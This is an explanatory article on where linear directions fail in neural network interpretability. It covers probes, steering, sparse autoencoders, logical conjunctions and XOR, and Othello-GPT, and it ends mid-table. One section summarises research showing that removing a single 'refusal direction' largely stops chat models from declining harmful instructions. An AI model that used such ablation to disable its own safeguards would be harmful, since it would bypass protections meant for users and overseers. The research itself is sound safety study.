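# Where linear directions fail in interpretability: conjunctions, curved encodings and concepts computed over several layers

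## How linear tools read, add and remove a concept

Interpretability is the study of which properties of an input a trained neural network represents, where it represents them, and how those representations shape its output. Many of the field's tools assume that a concept, such as "this text is in French" or "this request is harmful", is a direction, meaning a fixed vector in the space of the network's internal states. If the assumption holds, a researcher can detect the concept with a dot product, strengthen it by adding the vector, and remove it by subtracting the part of the state that lies along the vector. These operations take little compute and require no retraining.

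The linear assumption holds well for some concepts and fails for others. It can also hold for one purpose but not another. A vector that detects a concept almost perfectly may work poorly for changing it, and the network may not use that vector at all.

### The transformer in outline

Almost every large language model today is a transformer. It receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it predicts the token that comes next. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the computation in a few lines. An embedding table first turns the token at position i into a vector xᵢ, a list of numbers. This vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds two things to it:

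x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Attention carries information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head assigns a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, then computes a weighted sum of their transformed content. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model scores each vocabulary token by taking the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector for that token, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. This description leaves out normalisation and the encoding of word order.

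Each layer adds to the vector at each position, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is an activation, written h below. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has several thousand entries.

The dot product w·h multiplies the matching entries of the vectors w and h and sums the results. Attention and MLP blocks both begin by taking dot products of the activation with learned vectors. The next layer can therefore read a concept that lies along a direction with a single dot product, which is one reason to expect networks to represent concepts as directions.

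### The tools and their formulas

A linear probe is a classifier that computes w·h + b from an activation vector h and counts the concept as present when the result is above zero. Researchers fit the weights w and the offset b on activations from labelled examples, then score the probe on held-out examples. A common score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen example with the concept above a randomly chosen example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the probe separates the two groups perfectly.

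A simpler way to obtain a direction is to average the activations of each class and subtract one mean from the other, which gives v = μ₁ − μ₀. Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The result usually differs from the best probe's direction because it ignores how activations vary within each class. Fisher's linear discriminant, the classical formula for separating two groups, corrects for this with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the within-class covariance. It gives less weight to directions along which activations vary widely for reasons unrelated to the concept.

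Steering replaces h with h + αv during a run. The steering vector v is often the difference of means, and the number α sets the strength.

Removal by projection replaces an activation h with h − (h·v)v, where v has length one. The dot product h·v measures how much of v the activation contains, and subtracting that amount leaves an activation whose dot product with v is zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that setting this value to zero is not guaranteed to leave the activation at a meaningful location in activation space, and reports that one model, built on the RWKV architecture, produced nonsense after the projection.

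A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds many directions at once, without labels. It is a small network that researchers train to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … , with most fᵢ equal to zero.

Each dictionary entry, or latent, has a direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ. To compute the strength, the encoder takes the dot product of h with a fixed encoder vector, adds an offset, and outputs zero unless the result exceeds a threshold. The threshold makes the encoder nonlinear, but each latent still reads along one fixed vector and writes along another, dᵢ. The SAE method therefore still relies on the assumption that concepts are directions, and adds only the assumption that few of them are active at a time.

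The rebuilt activation doesn't exactly match the original, so the effect of removing a latent depends on what happens to the unexplained remainder. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and measured a normalised squared error of 0.21. They removed a set of latents by subtracting the terms fᵢdᵢ from the original activation, which leaves the remainder in place, along with any trace of the concept in it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) instead set the chosen strengths to zero and passed on the rebuilt activation, which removes the remainder as well as the chosen latents.

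Dictionaries can have more entries than the activation has dimensions because of superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions by means of overlapping directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, write the activation as a sum of feature values times representation vectors, h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ. A probe vector bᵢ for feature i then returns

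bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all other features j.

The second term, interference, stays small as long as few features are active and each probe vector is nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of the other features. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k of m features are active, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for linear probes to recover all of them, and that nearly that many are necessary. A nonlinear decoder needs only about k log(m/k). An activation whose number of dimensions falls between these two figures can hold features that a nonlinear decoder can recover in full but no set of linear probes can.

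### The hypothesis behind the tools

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, many of which assume the claim without testing it. The strong form is that networks represent all their features as directions, and the weak form is that they represent some of them this way. Counterexamples such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, have refuted the strong form. No counterexample can refute the weak form, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question is not one of those represented as directions.

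A different division concerns what "linear" is supposed to mean. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separate three claims:

- Subspace: the differences between matched pairs, such as "king" to "queen" and "man" to "woman", all lie along one line.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept's value.
- Intervention: adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing others.

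They prove connections between the three for the last step of a language model, where the probability of word y after context x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)). Here λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is the stored vector for the word. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then

λ·γ(queen) − λ·γ(king) = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If the bracketed difference points the same way for every male and female pair, that direction measures gender for all of them, so the subspace claim implies the measurement claim. An ordinary probe may do worse than this ideal one. For example, if the French texts in its training data were mostly about men, a probe for French could also partly measure whether a text is about men.

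A vector added to intervene on gender must have a positive dot product with the gender difference vector and a dot product of zero with the difference vector of every concept that can vary independently of gender, such as French versus English. It generally differs from the vector that measures gender. Park and colleagues show that the two are the same only under an inner product (a rule for computing angles) that makes independent concepts perpendicular.

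The ordinary rule for angles has no special status here. Multiplying one coordinate of every λ by ten and dividing the same coordinate of every γ by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it makes a steering vector ten times larger in that coordinate and a probe's weight ten times smaller. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues more generally that probe weights and steering vectors are different mathematical objects, even though they are stored in the same format. Swapping one for the other requires a choice of geometry, which most studies leave unstated.

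Lee and colleagues add that the main proofs cover only the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. There is no settled explanation for this mismatch. A paper about middle layers therefore cannot use those proofs to justify its claims.

They also argue that a claim of linearity can be tested only if it specifies a model, a location in that model, a definition of the feature and a dataset. Each of these can determine the result. GloVe, an older set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one. In two models, researchers found a linear relation from country to capital but none from company to chief executive. Work on a network trained on the board game Othello showed that even the wording of the feature's definition can affect the result.

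### Three tests for isolating a concept

Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation (can a linear function recover the feature?) from its use (does the rest of the network depend on it?). Together with the intervention claim of Park and colleagues, this gives three tests. A direction isolates a concept if

1. it reads the concept accurately on new data;
2. moving along it changes the concept without side effects on others;
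3. there is evidence that the model itself uses it in producing its output.

A direction can pass the first test and fail the others, as in this two-dimensional toy example, which uses a pair of features from Garg and colleagues. Suppose a text that mentions a cat adds (1, 0) to the activation, and a happy text adds (1, 1). The rest of the network computes its output from the second coordinate alone, which is 1 for happy texts and 0 for other texts. The probe w = (1, −1) reads "cat" without error. The last three columns show the result of steering with half of w, which adds (0.5, −0.5).

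| Text | Activation | Cat score w·h | Output | Activation after steering | Cat score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cat only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (1.5, −0.5) | 2 | −0.5 |
| Happy only | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | (2.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 |

Steering raises the cat score by 1 as intended, but it also lowers happiness by 0.5, so w fails the second test. Projection also changes happiness. Removing w from (2, 1) gives (1.5, 1.5), which has no cat but too much happiness. The third test fails too, because adding the true cat vector (1, 0) leaves the output unchanged in every row. This network stores the cat but never uses it. Steering along w changes the output by changing happiness, so an experimenter who watched only the output could wrongly conclude that the cat matters.

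*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a related problem in a network with three hidden units. The first unit carries the input to the output, the second varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the third is dormant in normal operation. Replacing the value along the sum of the second and third units' directions with the value from another input has the same effect on behaviour as doing so for the first unit.

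If all four kinds of text are equally common, the difference of class means is (1.5, 0.5) − (0.5, 0.5) = (1, 0), which is the right vector to add. It is a worse probe than w because it gives "cat only" and "happy only" the same score. It also depends on how often the two concepts occur together in the data. If three quarters of the cat texts are happy but only a quarter of the other texts are, the difference of means becomes (1.5, 0.5), which is the cat vector plus half the happiness vector.

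Real models show the same split between reading and steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, built a family of directions, (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives approximately a Fisher discriminant, and a very large λ gives the difference of means. To compare the directions fairly, they held the side effect of steering constant, measured as the average shift in next-token predictions on neutral sentences.

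In three models, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked better with directions nearer the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's answers only 21 to 64% as far as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, so the size of the gap depends on the concept. The control for side effects is partial, because two directions that disturb neutral text equally may still disturb the task by different amounts.

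The contamination in the toy case seems to matter in practice too. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) compared six models on 38 datasets to find out when a difference of means makes a good steering vector. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio, which correlated with steering success at r = 0.76. This ratio is the squared distance between the class means divided by the total variance within the classes. In synthetic data with a known true direction, it also closely tracked how well the difference of means recovered that direction. The evidence from real models is correlational, and the study did not check whether steering made the text less fluent.

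For the third test, Tiwari and colleagues took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and measured which SAE latents affect its score. Since h is roughly a sum of terms fᵢdᵢ, the probe's score w·h is roughly the sum of fᵢ(w·dᵢ), and the size of w·dᵢ shows how sensitive the probe is to latent i. They ranked the latents by this size, and again by how strongly each affects the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top entries. Removing latents high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing an equally small set that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random latents flipped 1%.

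Part of this gap comes from ranking latents by w·dᵢ, which does not account for how active each latent is. When Tiwari and colleagues instead chose latents by their actual contribution to the probe's score, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers, so the probe was more closely tied to the model's behaviour than its weights alone suggested. But the flips did not restore correct answers. In one run, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way.

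Some directions that are easy to read still fail to control the model. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of failures in medical language models, found no correlation between a probe's confidence on a case and the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002). Erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, which suggests that the direction was entangled with computation the task needed.

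### Where a single direction works

Refusal is the best-known success of linear tools. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that a single direction in each, computed as a difference of means, governs whether the model declines a request. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. Because both interventions worked across so many models, the results are strong evidence on the third test.

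Linear directions also work well for sentiment. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) found that manipulating a sentiment direction had a causal effect, whereas the same kind of manipulation with empathy directions gave at most partial control over a model's replies. Some SAE latents work well too. Anthropic's researchers found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and turning it up made the model write more about the bridge.

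Refusal looks less simple when it is divided into finer categories. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals on safety grounds and responses to requests beyond the model's abilities or questions too incomplete to answer. The directions differed clearly, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests, and its refusals of benign requests rose in step. The style of the refusal changed with the direction.

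Removal was more selective. After Joad and colleagues projected out the safety direction, the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. A single direction therefore works well for turning refusal on or off in general, but it does not isolate refusals made for safety reasons. In the SAE, Joad and colleagues found a core of latents shared by many kinds of refusal, and others that were active only for particular kinds.

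## Logical combinations: what one direction can separate

A conjunction, or AND, is present only when all of its component features are present. For example, a refusal made for safety reasons requires both that the model declines the request and that the request is harmful. An exclusive or, XOR, is present when exactly one of two features is present. Linear probes can read an AND but not an XOR, so the common claim that they cannot read logical combinations of features is only partly right. However, a probe for an AND has weaknesses that a probe for a single feature lacks.

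### Two features and four points

Suppose a network stores two features, x₁ and x₂, along perpendicular unit vectors. Each feature equals 1 when present and 0 when absent, so every input falls on one corner of a square.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A probe with weights (1, 1) computes x₁ + x₂. If each feature is either 0 or 1, a threshold of 1.5 classifies AND without error, and a threshold of 0.5 does the same for OR. AND and OR therefore share one direction, which also has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each component. The probe cannot distinguish a conjunction from one unusually strong feature. If x₁ is 2 and x₂ is absent, the sum is 2, so the AND probe wrongly classifies both as present. Steering along (1, 1) only adds some of each component.

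No choice of weights and threshold can compute XOR. Suppose the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b were positive at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and not positive at the other two corners. The first two scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, which would have to be positive. The scores at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum, but it would have to be zero or less. A linear probe can get at most three corners right, for example by computing OR, which gives 75% accuracy when all four corners are equally common. Both class means are then (0.5, 0.5), so their difference μ₁ − μ₀ is the zero vector and gives no direction.

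The 75% ceiling depends on the mix of examples. If each feature is present in a tenth of texts, independently of the other, both are present in only 1%, and a probe that computes OR scores 99% on XOR. Always answering "no" would score 82%. High accuracy on natural text is therefore weak evidence that a network has stored an XOR. A fair test must include all four combinations of the two features in equal numbers.

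### What a weighted sum captures

Accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold each input falls. A stricter measure is the share of a concept's variance explained by the best weighted sum of the features. Let y be the AND of k independent features, each present half the time, so that y = x₁x₂…xₖ.

- y equals 1 with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so its variance is 2⁻ᵏ(1 − 2⁻ᵏ).
- Each xᵢ has variance 1/4. Since xᵢ is always 1 when y is 1, the covariance of the two is 2⁻ᵏ − ½·2⁻ᵏ = ½·2⁻ᵏ.
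- Independent features explain variance separately, and each explains its squared covariance with y divided by its own variance, which comes to 2⁻²ᵏ.

The k features together explain k·2⁻²ᵏ. Dividing by the variance of y gives a share of k/(2ᵏ − 1).

The margin shrinks too, though more slowly. The plane x₁ + … + xₖ = k − ½ lies midway between the corner where all features are present and the corners where exactly one is missing. Its normal vector (1, …, 1) has length √k, so the full corner is 1/(2√k) from the plane. No other separating plane has a larger margin. The last column below shows how often normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction, moves the full corner across the plane.

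| Features in the AND | Variance explained | Distance to the plane | Full corner misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 67% | 0.35 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 43% | 0.29 | 7.4% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.16 | 21% |

Without noise, a linear probe separates the ten-way AND perfectly, even though the weighted sum explains only 1% of its variance. A method that treats the probe's score as the amount of the concept present would badly misjudge that amount, because the score rises steadily with the number of features present, while the AND is true only when all ten are.

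For XOR the explained share is zero. The covariance of XOR with x₁ is the probability of (1, 0) minus ½·½, which is ¼ − ¼, and the same holds for x₂. XOR is also exactly the part of a two-way AND that the sum misses, since

AND = ½(x₁ + x₂) − ½XOR.

### Giving the conjunction its own direction

This applies to features that a network has stored but not yet combined. An MLP layer can combine them because it is nonlinear. The usual nonlinear function in theoretical work is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. A neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise.

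Suppose x₁ stands for the first name "Michael" and x₂ for the last name "Jordan". Much of what a language model should predict about basketball follows from the full name and from neither half. A neuron that detects the pair can write a new vector v₁₂ into the residual stream, which then holds

h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + (x₁ AND x₂)v₁₂.

If v₁₂ is perpendicular to the other two vectors, a probe along it has a margin of ½, the same as for a single feature, and adding v₁₂ does not add either name. The new direction also makes XOR readable, because XOR = x₁ + x₂ − 2·AND. The weights v₁ + v₂ − 2v₁₂ give 0, 1, 1 and 0 at the four corners, though with a margin of only 0.20. Every logical function of two features is a weighted sum of x₁, x₂, their AND and a constant.

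The cost is one neuron per pair. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, far more than the number of neurons in a typical layer.

### How many conjunctions fit in a layer

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, asked how few neurons can make the AND of every pair of m features readable at once, a task they call universal AND. They assume that at most s features are active on any input. Their standard for "readable" is stricter than separation by a plane. Some vector r must satisfy |r·h − f| < ε on every input, where f is the 0-or-1 value of the AND. The stricter standard matters for later layers because if a plane separates two features only by a very thin margin, there may be no MLP layer that makes their AND separable.

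Their construction shares neurons among pairs:

1. Connect each of the d neurons to a random subset of the features, including each feature with a small probability p = log²m/√d. All connections have weight 1.
2. Give every neuron an offset of −1, so that it is active only when at least two features in its subset are present.
3. To read the AND of a particular pair, average the neurons whose subsets contain both members.

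If both members are present, all the neurons in the average are active. If only one is present, a neuron is active only when its subset also contains another active feature. This happens with probability p for each neuron, and p shrinks as d grows, so averaging keeps the error small. The required width grows only as a power of log m when each feature has its own input coordinate. If the inputs are in superposition, the layer must first recover them despite interference, and the width grows roughly as √m.

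These results are asymptotic, and the constants are very large. Shi, Li and colleagues point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that the first bound contains the eighth power of log m, which is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. The theorem shows that neurons can be shared on a large scale, but it doesn't predict how many ANDs a layer of ordinary size can hold.

Chaining such layers makes the errors grow. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate AND layers with error-correction layers, which push slightly wrong feature values back towards 0 or 1. They argue that a deep network of width m^(2/3)·s², up to logarithmic factors, can carry out a logical circuit of width m on nearly all admissible inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for this is a proof sketch.

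Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that a network able to compute any chosen list of m′ pairwise ANDs needs on the order of m′ log m′ parameters. Their proof relies on counting the possible orders of the outputs. There are m′! orders, and each is a different task, so the parameters need log₂(m′!) bits, or roughly m′ log₂ m′, to specify which task the network performs. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits and each layer has n² weights, then n must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′). Their construction comes close to this bound, with about √m′·log m′ neurons.

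Adler and Shavit's lower bound implies that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n new features in this setting, whereas the number of features they can store grows exponentially with n. Shi and colleagues explain that the bound does not rule out universal AND, which produces about m²/2 outputs from only √m neurons. The bound applies to a network whose parameters can select any task in a large family, while universal AND is a single fixed task.

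### What trained toy models learn

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a one-layer network on universal AND, typically with 100 inputs, 1,000 neurons and three active inputs at a time. The network learned a circuit in which every neuron connected to every input, whereas each neuron in the circuit Hänni and colleagues designed connects to only a few. Each connection had one of two weights, with representative values of 0.1 for about three quarters of the connections and −0.25 for the rest.

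For any pair of inputs, the neurons then fall into four classes according to their weights on those two inputs. The table shows the output of a neuron in each class when the offset is 0.05 and no other inputs are active.

| Class | Weights on x₁ and x₂ | Neither present | Only x₁ | Only x₂ | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
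| B2 | −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C | −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout: 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is exactly AND, and other weightings of the same four classes give XOR or any other function of the pair. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons. In Newgas's approximate analysis, the error variance falls roughly as 1/d in this dense circuit and as 1/√d in the sparse one, so the dense circuit is more accurate when few inputs are active. When ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, some of the trained networks output about 0.4(x₁ + x₂), close to the best weighted sum, instead of computing the conjunction.

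Other training tasks have produced sparser circuits. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained small networks on logical formulas made of many ANDs and examined the signs of the weights. They found that the two inputs of an AND tend to connect to the same small set of neurons, each of which computes a version of ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − b). Different ANDs use overlapping sets. As the formulas grew, the sets no longer fitted into the layer and accuracy broke down. There was no sign that the network had a second method.

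The training objective can determine whether neurons share work at all. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained a network of 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. When trained to minimise squared error, the network computed the ReLU perfectly for half the inputs and not at all for the rest. When they penalised the fourth power of the error, which weights large mistakes more heavily, the network handled all 100 inputs about equally well, using five to seven neurons for each input and each neuron for ten to twelve inputs. The task involves no conjunctions, so the result is evidence about how neurons share work, not about logic. Together, the three studies give little reason to expect one standard circuit for AND inside a language model.

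Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, and no training, already makes every pairwise AND readable. The readout gives a positive weight to neurons on which the two features have weights of the same sign and a negative weight to the others. These two groups of neurons differ on average only when both features are present, because weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite sign partly cancel. Probes for conjunctions are therefore hard to interpret, since a probe can find a conjunction that the network never learned to compute and that no later layer uses.

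### The arbitrary-XOR experiment

Hänni and colleagues suggested that this could explain a puzzling result from the same year. Sam Marks had tried to refute the idea that language models make the XOR of arbitrary features linearly readable, but found evidence for it.

Marks used Meta's Llama-2-13B and short statements about cities, such as "The city of Bangkok is in Thailand". Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", half contained "not", and each was either true or false. Marks trained linear probes on the layer 14 activations at each statement's final full stop and tested them on the 20% of statements held out. As expected, the probes identified the speaker and the negation. They also identified almost perfectly the XOR of the two, which is whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" is present. A model has no obvious use for this information. Results were similar for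 the other XORs, including one for random texts that ended with two words, either "true" or "false" and either "banana" or "shed".

As a control, Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices and repeated the test. Probes could still read the speaker and the negation in the shuffled model, but the probe for their XOR scored no higher than 75%, the accuracy it would get by reading OR instead. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation from random weights, since the shuffled model was also a large random network. It does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees that a good readout exists but not that a probe can find it from about 2,400 statements in a space of 5,120 dimensions. The small dataset caused other oddities, including probes that scored below chance in the control, and Marks repeated the experiment with 10,000 texts.

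The effect may be weaker elsewhere. In the comments on Marks's report, one researcher reported preliminary results from a similar test on an unreleased model, using 100,000 Amazon reviews and the XOR of speaker and sentiment. Probes scored over 90% on each feature separately but at most 75% on the XOR. Another commenter tested the very small model Pythia-70M and exceeded 75% only at the last layer, at one stage of training.

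Marks and the commenters proposed several explanations:

- **Interference.** The model may write "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present, for example because both features rely on some of the same attention heads. If the vector for x₁ changes from v₁ to v₁ + δ when x₂ is present, the activation contains the term x₁x₂δ. This is an AND with its own small direction, and a probe with a large weight along δ can recover XOR from it.
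- **Correlated features.** The model may compute many other features that each correlate slightly with the AND of the two, and a probe can add up these traces. Marks favoured this explanation, while doubting that random features would have enough such correlates to give near-perfect accuracy.
- **Usefulness.** An XOR with "not" is useful for judging truth, because negation reverses the truth of a statement. This does not explain the XOR with "banana".
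- **Speculative computation.** Early layers may compute many combinations because a later layer could need some of them.

The first two explanations predict that XOR directions are faint, and some evidence supports this. Marks ranked the directions in activation space by how much the activations vary along them. Negation lay along the first and the speaker along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards. In one commenter's small simulation with random ReLU networks, XOR became readable only when the input held many copies of each feature. Transformers do store features redundantly, but perhaps not to that extent. None of this evidence cleanly distinguishes between the explanations. Marks also did not check whether later layers use the XOR directions, which is the third test for isolating a concept.

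### When a constant feature changes

Marks worried that any linear probe could learn the wrong feature. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for feature a on texts in which another feature, b, never varies. On those texts a and "a XOR b" carry the same information, so the probe could learn either. If it learned "a XOR b", its answers will be reversed when b changes.

How much damage this does depends on the strength of the XOR direction. Write a and b as +1 or −1. Their product ab records whether they agree, which is XOR with the sign reversed. Let the activation contain a·v + c·ab·u, where v and u are perpendicular vectors of length one and c is the relative strength of the XOR direction. If b is always +1 in training, the difference of means points along v + cu, and the probe's score is

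(v + cu)·(a·v + c·ab·u) = a(1 + c²b).

In training, the score is a(1 + c²). After b changes to −1, it is a(1 − c²). When the two directions are equally strong (c = 1), the score is always zero, so it gives no information about a. At c = ½, the score falls from 1.25a to 0.75a, so the probe still gives the right answers but tolerates less noise. If c is greater than 1, the answers are reversed.

Real probes often survive such changes, which suggests that c is usually small. One possible reason is that the usual training methods for probes penalise large weights. In Newgas's circuit, a single feature could be read with weights no larger than 4, while XOR required weights of up to about 13. In Marks's data, a probe for truth trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's. A probe trained on statements without "not" transferred much less well to negated ones.

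*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) examines this failure with negation, which had undermined earlier attempts to detect lies from activations. In several Llama and Gemma models, one direction separates true from false affirmative statements, and another separates true from false negated statements. The plane spanned by these two directions also contains a general truth direction, the same for both kinds of statement, and a direction whose sign flips with negation. This sign-flipping direction matches the XOR of truth and negation, so the equation above applies with negation as b. Training on both kinds of statement can recover the general direction, because ab then no longer coincides with a.

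A probe trained on data that varies one known feature can still fail when other features change. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, tested truth probes across different kinds of conversation. The probes transferred well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly in some other cases. This result is consistent with Marks's argument but doesn't confirm it, because changing the format alters many things besides the sign of an XOR.

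### Othello: the same data under two names

A network trained on the board game Othello shows the extreme case, in which a change in one feature reverses a probe's answers. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and a move flips every opposing disc it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. Nonlinear probes could recover the board state from its activations, but linear probes did poorly. At the time, this looked like good evidence that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form.

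Nanda found a different explanation in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and for each square it records whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. A disc is "mine" if it is black and black is to move, or white and white is to move. So "mine" is the XOR of "the disc is black" and "white is to move", and "the disc is black" is the XOR of "mine" and "white is to move". If a network stores one of these concepts as a direction, along with whose turn it is, no linear probe can read the other unless the network also computes the combination.

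Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) measured the difference in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, using probes that classified each square as empty or as holding one of two kinds of disc.

| Probe | First layer tested | Fifth layer tested | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
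| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours". These probes choose among three answers, so the 75% in the first row is not the XOR ceiling from the four-corner example. Averaged over a whole game, about half the squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would score roughly 73%, only slightly below the linear colour probe.

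Nanda also trained linear probes only on moves where one colour was to play. With the turn fixed, "black" and "mine" are the same concept, and the probes were nearly perfect. They also worked reasonably well on the other player's moves once Nanda reversed their output. In the last equation, if a is the colour and b is the turn, c is far greater than 1 because the network stores their XOR and barely stores the colour. Nanda suspected that the earlier nonlinear probes had read "mine" and the turn separately and then computed their XOR.

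The network also uses the directions for "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues added them to the residual stream to change the owner of one disc, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as good as the 0.12 from a more complicated method based on the nonlinear probe. Some attention heads attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. One neuron in a later layer seemed to compute a three-way AND of the new features: square C0 is empty, D1 holds an opposing disc, and E2 holds one of the player's own. The three squares lie on a diagonal, so a disc placed on C0 would capture the one on D1.

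The board directions explain only part of how the network plays. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes has the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the complete board becomes readable. Changing the board directions still changes the predicted moves in these late positions, so Nanda and colleagues proposed that the network uses more than one method at once. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may often be enough.

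## Adding and combining directions: what a sum loses

To steer a model towards two concepts at once, researchers usually add the two vectors and replace h with h + α(v₁ + v₂). This raises each feature by α on every input, whatever the input already contains, which is not the same as specifying "1 and 2". Whether the model then behaves as it would on a text with both features depends on the layers that process the result.

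### A threshold after the sum

The table shows the effect of adding α(v₁ + v₂) just before the neuron described earlier, which computes the AND of two features as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

| Text contains | α | Features after steering | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0 | 0 |
| Only x₁ | 0.4 | (1.4, 0.4) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.4 | (1.4, 1.4) | 1 | 1.8 |
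| Neither | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |
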